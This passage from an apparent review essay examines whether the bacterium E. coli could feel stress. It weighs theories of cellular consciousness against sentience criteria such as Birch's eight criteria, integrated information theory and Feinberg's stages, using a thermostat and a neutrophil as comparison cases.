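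Robinson and colleagues give an example of how a likeness to animals can mislead. The soil bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* swims towards GABA, which plant roots release, and so finds roots to infect. GABA also carries signals between neurons in the human brain, so the bacterium's response to it could look like a trace of mental life.

Reber's choice of words makes the argument from behaviour look stronger than it is. He and his colleagues explain that they use "sentience", "cognition" and "consciousness" loosely on purpose, partly to avoid endless requests for definitions. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio accepts that bacteria behave in remarkable ways but denies that this behaviour expresses true consciousness. Reber and his colleagues think he disagrees with them only about labels. If that were so, saying that bacteria feel pain would add nothing to saying that they detect and avoid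 harm, and Damasio could agree to it. CBC is interesting because it is a stronger claim than this, so its supporters need the distinction between behaviour and consciousness that they have set aside.

Morsella and Reyes (2016) point out that neurons control the narrowing of the pupil as well as conscious pain, yet people feel only the pain. If every neuron is conscious, why isn't every process that neurons carry out? Reber can consistently answer that the neurons in the pupil's reflex feel something that the person doesn't share. But then CBC can't use conscious cells to explain why some processes in people are conscious and others aren't, because both kinds of process involve them. Reber would still need an account of how the brain is organised, which the theories he rejects are meant to provide.

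### Anaesthetics

If a drug that removes human consciousness also affects plants and single cells, perhaps they have something like consciousness too. The physiologist Claude Bernard showed in the 1870s that ether stops the leaves of the sensitive plant from folding when touched. In 2018 Ken Yokawa, František Baluška and colleagues found that a Venus flytrap exposed to ether lost its electrical signals and stopped snapping shut, then recovered once the ether was removed. Reber and colleagues devote a chapter of *The Sentient Cell* to anaesthetics and their targets in cells. They ask why a species that feels no pain would be sensitive to compounds that block pain, and why injured plants would make such compounds.

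Robinson and colleagues answer the two questions separately. General anaesthetics act on ion channels and other cell parts that plants also have in some form, so we would expect them to disturb plants whether or not plants feel anything. Anaesthetics even affect purified enzymes, which have no consciousness. In 1984, Nicholas Franks and William Lieb found that a wide range of anaesthetics blocked purified luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, at about the concentrations that anaesthetise animals.

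Plants make morphine, cocaine and nicotine for a different reason, which is to defend themselves against animals and infections. They store these drugs in sealed compartments or special cells, and release them when an animal breaks the tissue open. By then the cell that held the drug is dead, and barriers protect its living neighbours. Plants also lack the targets through which these drugs relieve pain in animals. This evidence suggests that poppies make morphine to sedate the animals that eat them.

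Painkillers counted as evidence in Sneddon's trout because trout have nerves and a brain for morphine to act on. A drug that stops a plant or a bacterium moving shows only that the movement depended on something the drug blocks. Even a drug that stopped only some responses and left other movement intact would be hard to interpret. Deleting one receptor gene makes *E. coli* ignore certain repellents but still swim normally, and the obvious explanation is that the cell no longer detects those repellents.

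Mallatt and Feinberg complained that Reber hadn't supplied supporting data. In 2018 Reber replied that they were right and offered what he called a partial remedy. Most of what he and his colleagues have added since concerns behaviour and drug sensitivity, both of which a cell could have without feeling anything.

### Norris's competitive coherence

In *Competitive Coherence Generates Qualia in Bacteria and Other Living Systems* (2021), the microbiologist Vic Norris tries to identify which process in a bacterium might produce feeling. He starts from a practical problem. At any moment *E. coli* uses only some of its genes and enzymes, and those in use have to work together and follow sensibly from what the cell was doing before. A cell that made heat-shock and cold-shock proteins at the same time would lose out to its rivals.

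Norris compares this to picking an amateur football team. This week's players are likely to play next week because they are there to arrange the transport. But the players also have to suit each other, so choosing one goalkeeper affects who else gets in. He calls the influence of the previous state the *Next* process and the influence of the members already chosen the *Now* process. *Competitive coherence* is the competition between these two processes to fill each place.

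His computer program works with 100 numbered elements, three of them active at a time. Each element has two lists of up to 30 other elements. Its *Now* list records which elements have been active together with it, and its *Next* list records which have been active just afterwards. Suppose elements 7, 29 and 31 are active. The program chooses the next three as follows:

1. It counts the entries in the *Next* lists of 7, 29 and 31. Element 14 appears most often and takes the first place.
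2. It looks at element 14's *Now* list, where 59 scores highest. The leading candidate left from the *Next* count is 45, which has a higher score than 59 and takes the second place.
3. It adds element 45's *Now* list to the count. This raises the score of 59, which now beats the next candidate, 72, and takes the last place.

Norris trained the program to answer the repeating inputs 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 with the outputs 100, 99, 99, 100, 98. The inputs 2 and 3 each need a different answer the second time, so the program can succeed only by keeping track of what came before. Rewards and punishments changed how often elements appeared in each other's lists, and the program learned the task. Norris reports that it couldn't learn when he added the two scores together instead of letting them compete, but he doesn't show those results. In a larger version with 13 active elements out of 1,000, *Next* filled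 the first seven places and *Now* became dominant towards the end.

This is a model of how a system might select coherent states. It may be a good one for *E. coli*, where a protein made in one state can switch on genes for the next, but the simulation used no measurements from bacteria. Norris then connects the model to feeling by proposing that reaching each state corresponds to a *quale*, the philosophers' term for the felt quality of an experience, such as the blueness of blue. His reason is that the patterns of connection are structured, differentiated and unified, as some theorists say experiences are.

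Norris doesn't claim that his program feels anything, and he remarks that a map isn't the territory. But the program has the patterns of connection, so if it lacks qualia, the patterns aren't enough, and feeling must require something else about a living cell. Norris says that only systems associated with life show competitive coherence, but he doesn't explain what life contributes to the feeling. Levin's functional definition of stress doesn't explain this either.

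Norris suggests that a cell might enjoy swimming steadily and suffer when it tumbles, feel sated when well supplied with ribosomes, and feel anxious when it divides. He offers these only as possibilities, and the first fits chemotaxis badly. Because *E. coli* adapts exactly, it tumbles about as often in a uniformly rich broth as in a uniformly poor one, roughly once a second. If tumbling hurt, the cell would be in pain about once a second even in the richest broth. Norris suspects that qualia have important effects only at much higher levels, such as ecosystems or the whole planet.

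### Particles in the cytoplasm

Dicks, Pohl and Botha, microbiologists at two South African universities, defend bacterial sentience against Robinson and colleagues. *Bacterial Sentience Is Determined by the Stochastic, Chaotic, and Deterministic Behavior* (July 2026) reviews other people's experiments and models. Robinson and colleagues had described bacterial sensing as largely simple two-step pathways. Dicks and colleagues reply that bacteria also respond through the cytoplasm, the crowded fluid that fills the cell.

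The physical findings are interesting in themselves. In an inactive cell the cytoplasm behaves almost like glass, and its neighbours hold each large particle in a kind of cage. Metabolism makes it more fluid, so that the particles escape and move about. Dicks and colleagues describe a model that puts the random force on particles in an active cell at about 0.57 piconewtons, or trillionths of a newton. They also give a formula for the force on a single protein:

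*F* = *k*B*T*/*a*

Here *k*B is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the temperature and *a* the size of the protein. For a protein 10 nanometres across at 300 kelvin, this gives (1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300)/10⁻⁸, or about 0.4 piconewtons. The formula has no term for metabolism, so it gives the same result for a protein in a dead cell at that temperature.

Dicks and colleagues also cite work by Choudhary and colleagues on *E. coli* under oxidative stress. The activity of the bacterium's protective genes can rise and fall regularly or become chaotic. Chaotic activity follows fixed rules, but tiny differences grow until nobody can predict it. Dicks and colleagues think this disorder helps a population, because cells that differ are unlikely to all die from the same stressor. That is plausible and testable, but chaos alone isn't a sign of feeling, since the weather is chaotic too.

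Dicks and colleagues' claim that bacteria are sentient rests on defining bacterial sentience as the ability to respond to stimuli from outside and to reactions in the cytoplasm, passing on signals that turn genes on or off. *E. coli* meets this definition because OxyR turns on genes in the presence of peroxide. A human skin cell in a dish meets it too. The definition describes sensing, and Robinson and colleagues have never denied that bacteria sense. Dicks and colleagues also say that bacteria are conscious, but that their consciousness can't be compared to that of animals with a central nervous system. They don't say what it would include beyond responding.

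They mention quantum effects as another possible source of sentience, but warn that the idea is highly debated. In one simulation they describe, the quantum states of potassium ions last about 100 picoseconds inside a channel. A tumble lasts about a tenth of a second, a billion times longer. Something would have to connect the two timescales before these effects could help explain even the cell's behaviour.

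### Valence as biological value

Pamela Lyon approaches feeling more cautiously. Biologists still dispute whether microbes know anything about their surroundings, but the idea that they do is old, and Lyon (2015) traces it back through Washburn and Jennings. In *Valuing what happens* (2021), she and Franziska Kuchling applied this approach to valence. Psychologists often divide the core of an emotion into valence and arousal, which is how worked up a person is. Lyon and Kuchling instead start from survival, arguing that an organism that can't tell advantage from harm soon dies, so every living thing needs some way of valuing what happens to it. They treat this valuing as valence and propose a framework for studying it in any organism, with or without neurons.

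Their account fits *E. coli* in at least one respect, because the value of a condition can depend on the state of the cells. In 2007 Hanna Salman and Albert Libchaber found that *E. coli* swims towards warmth in a sparse culture and towards cold in a dense one. The change comes from a shift in balance between two kinds of receptor. Human preferences also vary with the body's condition, as when food loses its appeal after a large meal.

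Lyon and Kuchling describe functional valence, which human experiments suggest can occur without felt valence. In 2005 Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger flashed smiling or angry faces at people too briefly for them to notice. Thirsty people then poured and drank more of a fruit drink after the smiling faces than after the angry ones. The faces altered how much they valued the drink, but the drinkers didn't report feeling any different. The questions may have missed a faint change in mood.

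Lyon and Kuchling give a good reason to look for value in bacteria, but they treat whether bacteria feel anything as a further question. Their subtitle refers to valence "and (potentially) affect", where affect means the felt side of emotion.

### What would count against these theories

Reber and colleagues write that consciousness is private by definition and so "unsuited to outside measurement". They mean this as a difficulty for every theory, but it makes CBC especially hard to test, because CBC's distinctive claim is about organisms that can't report anything. If careful experiments showed that no bacterium can learn an association within its lifetime, Reber would lose one of his arguments, but he could still hold that bacteria feel.

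CBC's claim that life and sentience always go together offers the best prospect for a test. Reber and colleagues think a cell is sentient because its parts allow it to detect, evaluate and represent events. In 2016 Clyde Hutchison and colleagues built a bacterium with only 473 genes, which grows and divides in a rich broth. If biologists could simplify such a cell until it grew without evaluating or adjusting to anything, it would be alive but would lack what supposedly makes cells sentient. Reber would then have to give up either the claim about all life or his account of what makes cells sentient, unless he replied that growth itself involves evaluation. That reply would leave the word "evaluation" with very little meaning.

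Competitive coherence is easier to test as a model of biology than as a theory of experience. Researchers could record which genes *E. coli* uses from one minute to the next and see whether a contest between *Next* and *Now* predicts the changes better than adding the two influences together. If adding them worked better, the model would be wrong about bacteria. Norris's claim about qualia can be tested only in its strong version, in which qualia help determine what a system does next. If that version is right, the cell should sometimes enter a state that its chemistry alone would not have produced. If qualia merely accompany the cell's states, no measurement of the cell could count against the claim.

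Dicks and colleagues hold that random, chaotic and predictable behaviour all contribute to sentience, so finding any one of them supports the theory. By their definition, only a bacterium that responded to nothing would be insentient. If an experiment showed that suppressing chaos makes no difference to survival under stress, it would refute a claim about how populations protect themselves, but not the definition of sentience.

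If what organisms approach and avoid had little to do with what helps or harms them, that would count against valence as Lyon and Kuchling describe it. Isolated mismatches, such as *E. coli* swimming towards chemicals that it can't use, aren't enough, because a rough guide to value can still be useful. Even a general mismatch wouldn't test whether the cell finds anything pleasant, since it could swim the same way whether or not it did.

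## Criteria for feeling, applied to E. coli

If *E. coli* would swim the same way with or without feelings, its swimming can't be a *marker* of sentience, which is an observable feature whose presence raises the probability that something is sentient. A marker occurs more often in things that feel than in things that don't, but it can have exceptions. Coughing is a marker of a chest infection because infected people cough more than others, though some don't cough and many coughs have another cause.

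Finding a marker of sentience can be much stronger evidence for sentience than failing to find it is against. Suppose that 60% of sentient creatures have some ability and only 6% of insentient ones do. Finding the ability in a new creature multiplies the odds of sentience by ten, while failing to find it multiplies them by 0.4/0.94, or about 0.43. Someone who began at 50% would move to 91% after finding the ability and to 30% after failing to find it.

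### Calibrating markers on people

Nobody can work out such percentages across species without already knowing which species are sentient. Researchers therefore start with people, who can say whether they noticed a stimulus, and compare what people can do when they notice it with what they can do when they don't.

Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, collect responses that seem to occur without feeling and call them "red herrings". Their evidence comes from people unaware of a stimulus, spinal cords cut off from the brain, mammals and birds without a forebrain, plants, and single-celled organisms. A rat without a forebrain cries out when hurt, turns to the injury, licks it and may attack, but goes back to grooming as soon as the stimulus stops. Such rats also respond more eagerly to sugar when short of food. Even a rat's severed spinal cord can learn to keep a leg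 flexed to avoid shocks to the foot.

These results weaken most of the behavioural evidence for feeling in *E. coli*. The bacterium approaches and withdraws, tells chemicals apart, adapts to a constant stimulus and changes its preferences with its condition. Mason and Lavery assume from the start that single-celled organisms feel nothing, and defenders of bacterial sentience could fairly object to this. But the argument depends little on that assumption, because severed spinal cords, animals without forebrains and unaware people show similar responses. Someone could still suppose that a severed spinal cord feels something, and Mason and Lavery accept that certainty is impossible.

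Abilities that disappear along with awareness are more promising. People with damage to the visual cortex may report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but still open their fingers to about the right width when they reach for an object there. This ability is called blindsight. They can't do this if, after the object appears, they have to wait two seconds before reaching. Keeping visual information for two seconds therefore looks like a marker of conscious sight in humans. Mason and Lavery suggest that possible markers of sentience include tasks that use working memory, certain kinds of learning from reward, reports of one's own state, and abilities such as recalling a particular past event.

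*E. coli* passes a literal reading of the two-second test, because its methyl groups carry information about past concentrations for several seconds, but this is poor evidence that it feels anything. The delay is evidence of awareness in people because they quickly lose visual information they aren't aware of, and a bacterium stores information by completely different means. Similarly, working out 347 × 286 is good evidence that a person is awake, but a calculator can do it without being awake.

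The test works better on animals closely related to humans. In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig studied macaques with damage to the visual cortex. The monkeys could touch lights in the affected part of their visual field, but when they could signal "no light" instead, they did. Their brains are enough like ours to make blindsight a reasonable interpretation. The less a creature resembles humans, the less certain it is that a task depends on awareness, or that a response people make unconsciously is also unconscious in that creature. Mason and Lavery add that a person who is briefly unaware of something may be a poor model for a creature that is never aware of anything.

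### Anderson and Adolphs's features

The neuroscientists David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs proposed in 2014 that biologists could recognise emotional states in other species by their general properties. *Integrative Model of Human-Animal Interactions* lists four. Emotions have valence, meaning they are positive or negative. They are scalable, so they can be weak or strong. They persist after whatever triggered them has gone. They also generalise, meaning different triggers can cause the same emotion, and it can occur in different settings. A woman who has escaped a fierce dog may still be shaking after the gate has shut, and may jump when a door slams.

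*Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila* shows how to test for these features. The researchers put flies in an open arena and measured how much they walked and how closely they kept to the walls. Longer periods of isolation, sexual deprivation or shaking changed both measures more, which suggests scalability. Most treatments ended before the test, so the measured effects had persisted. Positive and negative treatments had opposite effects on wall-following, which the researchers took as a sign of valence. Several different treatments affected the same behaviour, as one would expect if the state generalises.

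In *E. coli*, the best candidate is the general stress response, which the sigma factor RpoS controls. It does well on generalisation because many different stressors raise RpoS, and the response to one stressor can also protect the cell against others (cross-protection). *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* describes a "fan-in/fan-out" arrangement in animals, in which many triggers feed into one state that produces many coordinated responses. RpoS fits this description, though it works through genes instead of nerves.

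The response is also scalable, at least inside the cell. In 2017 Garrett Wong, Daniel Stoebel and colleagues compared *E. coli* that made different amounts of RpoS. Some genes changed their activity in proportion to the amount, some responded strongly to a little RpoS, and others hardly responded until there was a lot. A small rise in RpoS therefore produces a different pattern of gene activity from a large one. The experiment varied RpoS directly, so it doesn't show how closely the response follows the severity of a stressor.

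Whether the state persists depends on whether it includes only RpoS or also the protective proteins that RpoS turned on. A well-fed cell destroys half its RpoS in about two minutes. If production stopped when food returned, only (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, would remain after ten minutes. But many of the protective proteins are stable, so the cell loses them mainly by sharing them between its daughters. In a cell that divides every 30 minutes, 79% of such a protein would remain after ten minutes and 6% after two hours. One could call these lasting effects a persistent state, but a suntan also lasts after exposure to the sun ends.

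Valence is the most doubtful of the four criteria. The RpoS response follows conditions that are bad for the cell, and it has something like an opposite, since RpoS shifts the cell away from growth and towards protection. But a negative state should make an organism try to get away, and RpoS doesn't drive escape from acid or toxins. Chemotaxis does that through separate proteins, and cells that lack RpoS can still swim. *E. coli* has functional valence, but mostly in chemotaxis and not in the RpoS response, which meets the other three criteria.

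The general stress response has two of the features fairly clearly, a third on a generous reading, and the fourth only in a weak sense. Whether that is enough to count as an emotion depends partly on the definition. *Animal emotion* quotes a proposal to study "emotion primitives", the building blocks of emotion, that defines an emotion as "an internal CNS state". *E. coli* has no central nervous system (CNS), so it fails this definition however it behaves. *Integrative Model of Human-Animal Interactions*, by contrast, presents Anderson and Adolphs's framework as covering even the most primitive organisms.

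Even if E. coli had all four features, that wouldn't show that it felt anything. The definition in *Animal emotion* puts "subjective" in brackets because an animal can have an emotion in this sense without a subjective response. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* notes that many researchers write "fear-like" or "anxiety-like" for the same reason. These features help biologists find states that organise behaviour, but natural selection would favour a graded, general defence even in a cell that felt nothing.

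Human cells have such a defence too, called the integrated stress response. Four enzymes detect different problems, including a shortage of amino acids, misfolded proteins and signs of a virus. All four attach a phosphate to the same protein, which slows most protein production and turns on protective genes. This response generalises at least as well as RpoS does, and it works in cells in a dish.

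### Trading harm against reward

A stricter criterion is whether an organism can weigh harm against benefit and change its behaviour accordingly. The physiologist Michel Cabanac argued that pleasure and displeasure provide a common scale for such decisions. In his view, someone deciding whether to cross a freezing room for a chocolate compares how bad the cold feels with how good the sweetness feels.

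Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes an experiment by Barry Magee and Robert Elwood with ninety shore crabs. The crabs, which prefer the dark, entered a brightly lit arena with two dark shelters. Half received an electric shock in the first shelter they chose. Most of these crabs returned to it in the next trial and received another shock. After that, many switched shelters and kept avoiding the original one in later trials without shocks. In a related unpublished study, crabs were more likely to leave a shelter after a shock when the light outside was dim, so the danger outside affected how they responded to the shock.

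*E. coli* also weighs opposing influences, as it did when Adler and Tso gave it an attractant and a repellent together. It makes trade-offs over longer periods too. Robinson and colleagues report that bacteria adjust the resources they devote to swimming and chemotaxis according to how much they could gain from them in their surroundings. The researchers don't regard this as the kind of decision-making animals do, because the cell's genes fix the relevant reaction rates and enzyme levels.

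That reason isn't enough to exclude feeling, since a crab's genes also shape how its brain weighs danger. A better reason is that the crab used its own experience to change its preference between two shelters, while *E. coli* adds up signals whose relative weights depend on its receptors. The bacterium makes trade-offs by a loose standard, but apparently not by one that requires learned values and very different kinds of need.

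The main objection to using trade-offs as a marker is that comparing two quantities is easy enough for a pair of kitchen scales. Neutrophils, a type of human white blood cell, do something closer to what *E. coli* does. In 2002 Bryan Heit and colleagues placed neutrophils between two attractants, a type that bacteria release and a type that the body's own cells release. The neutrophils mostly crawled towards the bacterial type. This helps them find infections, but few people take it as evidence that neutrophils have feelings.

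### Open-ended learning

Ginsburg and Jablonka propose a much more demanding marker, *unlimited associative learning*. An animal with this ability can learn about a new combination of features, such as a striped blue object that smells of lemon, and distinguish it from other combinations of the same features. It can learn new actions, connect events separated in time, and change its behaviour when something good turns bad. It can also build on what it has learned. For example, a rat that learns that a tone predicts a shock, and then that a light predicts the tone, becomes afraid of the light even though no shock has ever followed it.

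Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that to learn in this open-ended way, an animal has to combine features into a whole, keep information available over time, give it a value, and make it available to many other processes. They think a minimally conscious creature needs the same capacities. If so, an animal that can learn this way has all the capacities needed for consciousness.

*E. coli* fails this test on present evidence, since nobody has convincingly shown one cell learning even a single association, let alone building a second on the first.

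Lacking the ability is weaker evidence against consciousness than having it would be for consciousness. Ginsburg and Jablonka offer it as a positive marker and allow that a creature might be conscious without it. A man with severe amnesia may be unable to form many new associations, but he can still be in pain. Some parts of the ability may also occur without awareness. Mason and Lavery cite studies in which sleeping people, and guinea pigs without a forebrain, learned to connect two events separated in time. Those studies don't show that the full ability, which is the marker Ginsburg and Jablonka propose, can occur without awareness.

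### Eight criteria for crabs and octopuses

In 2021 Jonathan Birch and colleagues at the London School of Economics reported to the British government on whether octopuses, crabs and their relatives are sentient. They used eight criteria, four about the nervous system and four about behaviour. The reasoning was that pain should involve more than a local reflex, so an animal should be able to detect injury, bring that information together with other information in the brain, and use it flexibly. The table applies the criteria, in shortened form, to *E. coli*:

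| Criterion | Does *E. coli* meet it? |
|---|---|
| Nerve cells that respond to harmful stimuli (nociceptors) | No, although it has receptors for harmful chemicals |
| Brain regions that combine information from different senses | No |
| Nerve pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | No |
| Drugs or natural chemicals that act on the nervous system change its response to harm | No, since it has no nervous system |
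| Flexible trade-offs between harm and reward | Arguably, in a simple form |
| Protecting or tending the injured part of the body | No. It repairs broken DNA, but the break itself attracts the repair proteins |
| Associating harm with a neutral signal, or learning new ways to avoid it | No convincing evidence |
| Valuing a painkiller when injured | No known sign of it |

Birch and colleagues treated meeting seven or more criteria with high confidence as very strong evidence of sentience, and meeting five or six with high confidence as strong evidence. The evidence was very strong for octopuses and strong for true crabs. *E. coli* would meet none with high confidence, which puts it in the lowest category, where sentience is unknown or unlikely.

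The scheme can miss creatures that may well be sentient. Rethink Priorities cites an experiment in which injured honey bees didn't prefer food containing morphine, yet bees do well on many other measures. More seriously for E. coli, an organism without neurons can't meet the first four criteria, however it behaves. Birch and colleagues had no reason to worry about this, because every animal they were asked about has a nervous system. An organism without neurons could still meet the other four in principle, which would count as substantial evidence under their scheme.

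### Theories that require a nervous system

Antonio and Hanna Damasio hold that a nervous system is part of what makes feeling possible. In *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* (2024), they argue that consciousness began with homeostatic feelings such as hunger, thirst, pain and malaise, through which an organism experiences how well its body is doing. Felt stress would presumably be one of these feelings.

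On their account, these feelings come from a close exchange between the body and the nerves that monitor it. Many of those nerve fibres have little or no insulation, so molecules around them can affect their activity. Some of the nerve cells also lie outside the blood-brain barrier. Because the nervous system is inside the body it monitors, it can both detect an injury and respond to it, for instance by releasing chemicals that reduce the pain.

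Damasio and Damasio call bacterial sensing "covert". In their view, a bacterium responds intelligently but doesn't know that it has sensed anything, because it can't represent its own situation. They attribute its intelligence more to the species than to the individual. They reject Reber's theory because they find nothing in his account of the cell that could produce the representations they consider essential.

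Much depends on what counts as a representation. The methyl groups on the receptors represent past concentrations in a minimal sense. Damasio and Damasio have in mind something richer, such as a map or picture of the body, which *E. coli* lacks. But they would have to explain why feeling bad requires a map. They also emphasise the exchange between nerves and body, but if feeling arises because signals mix with the body's chemistry, they mix even more thoroughly in a bacterium, since sigma-32 floats among the proteins whose damage it responds to. They could reply that an exchange needs both a body and something that monitors it, and that a single cell doesn't contain both. That reply is reasonable, but they would still have to explain how separate the monitor has to be.

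Feinberg (2025), in *Neurobiological emergentism*, divides the evolution of sentience into three stages and names *E. coli* as an example of the earliest:

| Stage | When it began | Examples | Sentient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | About 3.5 billion years ago | *E. coli*, amoebae | No |
| Presentient | About 570 million years ago | The worm *C. elegans*, sea slugs | In between |
| Sentient | 560 to 520 million years ago | Vertebrates, insects, crabs, octopuses | Yes |

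He thinks sentience emerges when a nervous system has enough neurons, specialisation among them, levels of organisation and interaction between those levels. His list for the sentient stage includes more than about 100,000 neurons, eyes that form images, and increasingly non-reflexive behaviour. The fish-like animal amphioxus has perhaps 20,000 neurons, which is too few.

Feinberg gives three reasons for excluding *E. coli*. It lacks the neural maps that he thinks produce mental images, and the nervous structures that he thinks produce emotion, and its behaviour is reflexive and fully explained by its molecules. The lack of maps may matter less for felt stress, since Feinberg says that hunger, pain and emotion don't need maps as precise as those for sight and touch. A complete molecular explanation doesn't rule out feeling. That leaves the missing nervous structures as his main reason.

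Feinberg has evidence that neural structures matter, because damage to parts of the human brain can change or remove feelings. But this evidence comes from animals that have brains. He also holds that different kinds of brain can produce sentience, so he includes both octopuses and insects. He therefore has to explain why a variety of neural structures can produce sentience but no arrangement of molecules in a single cell can. His answer is complexity, measured by the number and organisation of neurons. A defender of CBC would ask why he counts neurons and not the interacting molecules of a cell.

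### Integrated information and the global workspace

Two well-known theories of human consciousness describe it in more abstract terms, so one can at least try to apply them to a bacterium.

In Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory*, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another and so form a whole. The theory measures this with Φ (phi), which is roughly how much of the mutual influence disappears if one cuts the system at its weakest point. A chain in which signals travel only one way has a Φ of zero, and the chemotaxis path from CheA through CheY to the motor is such a chain. But active CheA also activates CheB, which makes CheA less active, and this loop could have a Φ above zero. By this reasoning, whatever little consciousness *E. coli* had would involve the receptors and their enzymes but not the motors.

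In 2017 William Marshall, Larissa Albantakis, Tononi and colleagues analysed a model of cell division in fission yeast, a single-celled fungus. The model was a small network of parts that were either on or off. They found that some of these parts formed an integrated group with a stable boundary. They presented this as a way to study the autonomy of living systems, and didn't claim that yeast feels anything.

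Doing the same for a whole bacterium is not feasible. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide *n* parts into two groups, or 511 for ten parts and about 6 × 10²⁹ for a hundred, and an *E. coli* cell contains millions of protein molecules. Researchers can simplify the system, but the result then depends partly on how they simplify it.

A Φ above zero would mean little to someone who doubts the theory, because very simple systems can have one. In 2014 Masafumi Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi described a "minimally conscious photodiode" with only two connected elements. The same year, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted this, but many critics took it as a reason to reject the theory. Even if the theory is right and *E. coli* has some experience, a positive Φ wouldn't show that the experience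 is unpleasant.

*Global workspace theory* gives a clearer negative result. Bernard Baars proposed it, and Stanislas Dehaene and others developed a version for the brain. According to the theory, many specialised processes work at the same time without consciousness and compete for access to a shared workspace. Information that enters the workspace becomes available to all the processes, and this broadcast makes it conscious. Someone who notices a smell of burning can talk about it, remember it, look for its source and decide to leave the house.

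A workspace has to combine information and broadcast that same information widely, but *E. coli* does these things in separate systems. Its receptor lattice combines signals but sends the result mainly to the motors. RpoS affects much of the cell but doesn't indicate which stress triggered it.

The usual objection is that global workspace theory describes human brains and doesn't specify how simple a workspace can be. A loose enough version might count a cell, or even an office with a noticeboard, as having a workspace. Anyone who loosens the theory that far needs a reason to think that such systems are conscious.

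### Counting features across species

Between May 2018 and June 2019, Rethink Priorities studied whether invertebrates are sentient. Its *invertebrate sentience table* covers 53 features that might indicate a capacity for good or bad experiences, in 18 groups of organisms. The researchers read the literature on each group and judged how likely it was to have each feature. They gave "likely yes" for a probability of at least 75% and "lean yes" for 50% to 75%, with matching categories below 50%. If they found no evidence either way, they recorded "unknown".

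| Group | "Likely yes" or "lean yes" | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit flies | 71.4% | 20.4% |
| Honey bees | 63.3% | 30.6% |
| *C. elegans* | 40.8% | 44.9% |
| Protists, mainly *Paramecium* | 24.5% | 42.9% |
| Moon jellyfish | 12% | 64% |
| Plants | 10.5% | 43.8% |
| Prokaryotes, including bacteria | 10.2% | 42.9% |

Prokaryotes seemed to have five of the 49 features counted and to lack 23, and the other 21 were unknown. The count is 49, not 53, probably because a few features call for a number or a comment instead of a judgement. The positive evidence included moving away from harmful chemicals and becoming more sensitive to a repeated stimulus. Of the 28 features with some evidence, prokaryotes seemed to lack 82%.

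Rethink Priorities stresses that the percentages don't measure how sentient a group is. Moon jellyfish, which have neurons, seem to have only one more of the features than bacteria, while *Paramecium* and its relatives have about twice as many as the jellyfish. Differences in how much each group has been studied explain part of this. Across the groups, the share of features marked "unknown" had a correlation of −0.86 with the share marked "present", partly because a feature can't be marked both. The features also differ in importance. Rethink Priorities' *features relevant to invertebrate sentience part 3* regards simple learning as poor evidence of sentience and context-dependent learning as better evidence, such as when flies learn that a colour means punishment in one setting and reward in another.

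The researchers included bacteria, protists and plants to see how often the features occur in organisms that most people believe aren't conscious. That makes sense for a study of invertebrates, because a feature that flies share with bacteria seems to be weaker evidence of feeling in flies. But this reasoning assumes that bacteria feel nothing, so the project can't independently support that assumption. Someone who already accepted CBC could take the presence of these features in bacteria as evidence that they are good markers of feeling.

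### Comparing *E. coli* with a thermostat and a blood cell

The table below includes two controls, an ordinary on/off thermostat and a human neutrophil in a dish, to help show which criteria are too easy to meet. Hardly anyone thinks a thermostat feels. Most people would say the neutrophil doesn't either, though CBC's supporters disagree.

| Criterion | *E. coli* | Thermostat | Neutrophil in a dish |
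|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Adolphs's four features | Two or three, with valence doubtful | One at most | Similar to *E. coli* |
| Trade-offs | Simple ones | No | Simple ones |
| Unlimited associative learning | No | No | No |
| Birch and colleagues' eight criteria | None clearly, one arguably | None | None clearly, one arguably |
| Homeostatic feelings (Damasio and Damasio) | No | No | No |
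| Neurobiological emergentism (Feinberg) | Sensing stage | Not alive | No nervous system |
| Integrated information | Perhaps slightly above zero | Zero or close to it, depending on the wiring | Perhaps slightly above zero |
| Global workspace | No | No | No |
| Rethink Priorities' features | 5 of 49, for prokaryotes as a group | Not assessed | Not assessed |

*E. coli* does better than the thermostat on several criteria, so the criteria identify something that living cells have and simple devices lack. But its results are almost the same as the neutrophil's. Anyone who takes the positive results as evidence that *E. coli* feels stress should be equally willing to say that their own blood cells do. CBC's supporters would accept that, but for everyone else it is a reason to think that the criteria *E. coli* satisfies are too easy to meet.

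### Whether the criteria rule out bacteria in advance

CBC's supporters, who object to theories of consciousness built around humans, could make a similar complaint about these criteria. Researchers choose features that people and other animals have, find that bacteria lack them, and conclude that bacteria don't feel. If researchers chose the features because animals have them, the conclusion may depend more on that choice than on whether bacteria feel.

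The complaint is fair for any criterion that mentions neurons. *E. coli* fails half of Birch and colleagues' list, as well as Damasio and Damasio's account and Feinberg's later stages, because it has no neurons, and no discovery about its behaviour could change that. The complaint is less fair for trade-offs, open-ended learning and a functional version of the global workspace, since these criteria don't rule out a single cell. If a bacterium learned that a harmless chemical predicted acid, and then that a second chemical predicted the first, it would show part of the learning that Ginsburg and Jablonka require.

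Critics of bacterial sentience still have to justify giving neurons a special role. *Animal sentience* discusses an example from the philosopher Matthias Michel. *Paramecium* backs away from strong salt or acid and sometimes fires tiny defensive threads called trichocysts. Most people don't infer pain from this because *Paramecium* has no central nervous system. But fish have no neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, and many researchers don't accept that as a reason to deny that fish feel pain. Birch uses the term "theory of defeaters" for an explanation of why lacking a central nervous system should block the inference from behaviour to pain when lacking a neocortex doesn't. *Animal sentience* suggests that researchers don't yet understand consciousness well enough to supply one.

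Experiments on people could help biologists choose criteria. Neuroscientists can show someone the same faint picture many times and compare their brain activity when they see it and when they don't. If the difference were consistently a general kind of organisation, such as signals circulating among many processes for a few tenths of a second, biologists could look for it in a cell. If it depended on something only neurons can do, biologists would have evidence for excluding bacteria, rather than excluding them only by their choice of criteria. Either result would leave open whether feeling could also arise in a way unlike anything in humans.

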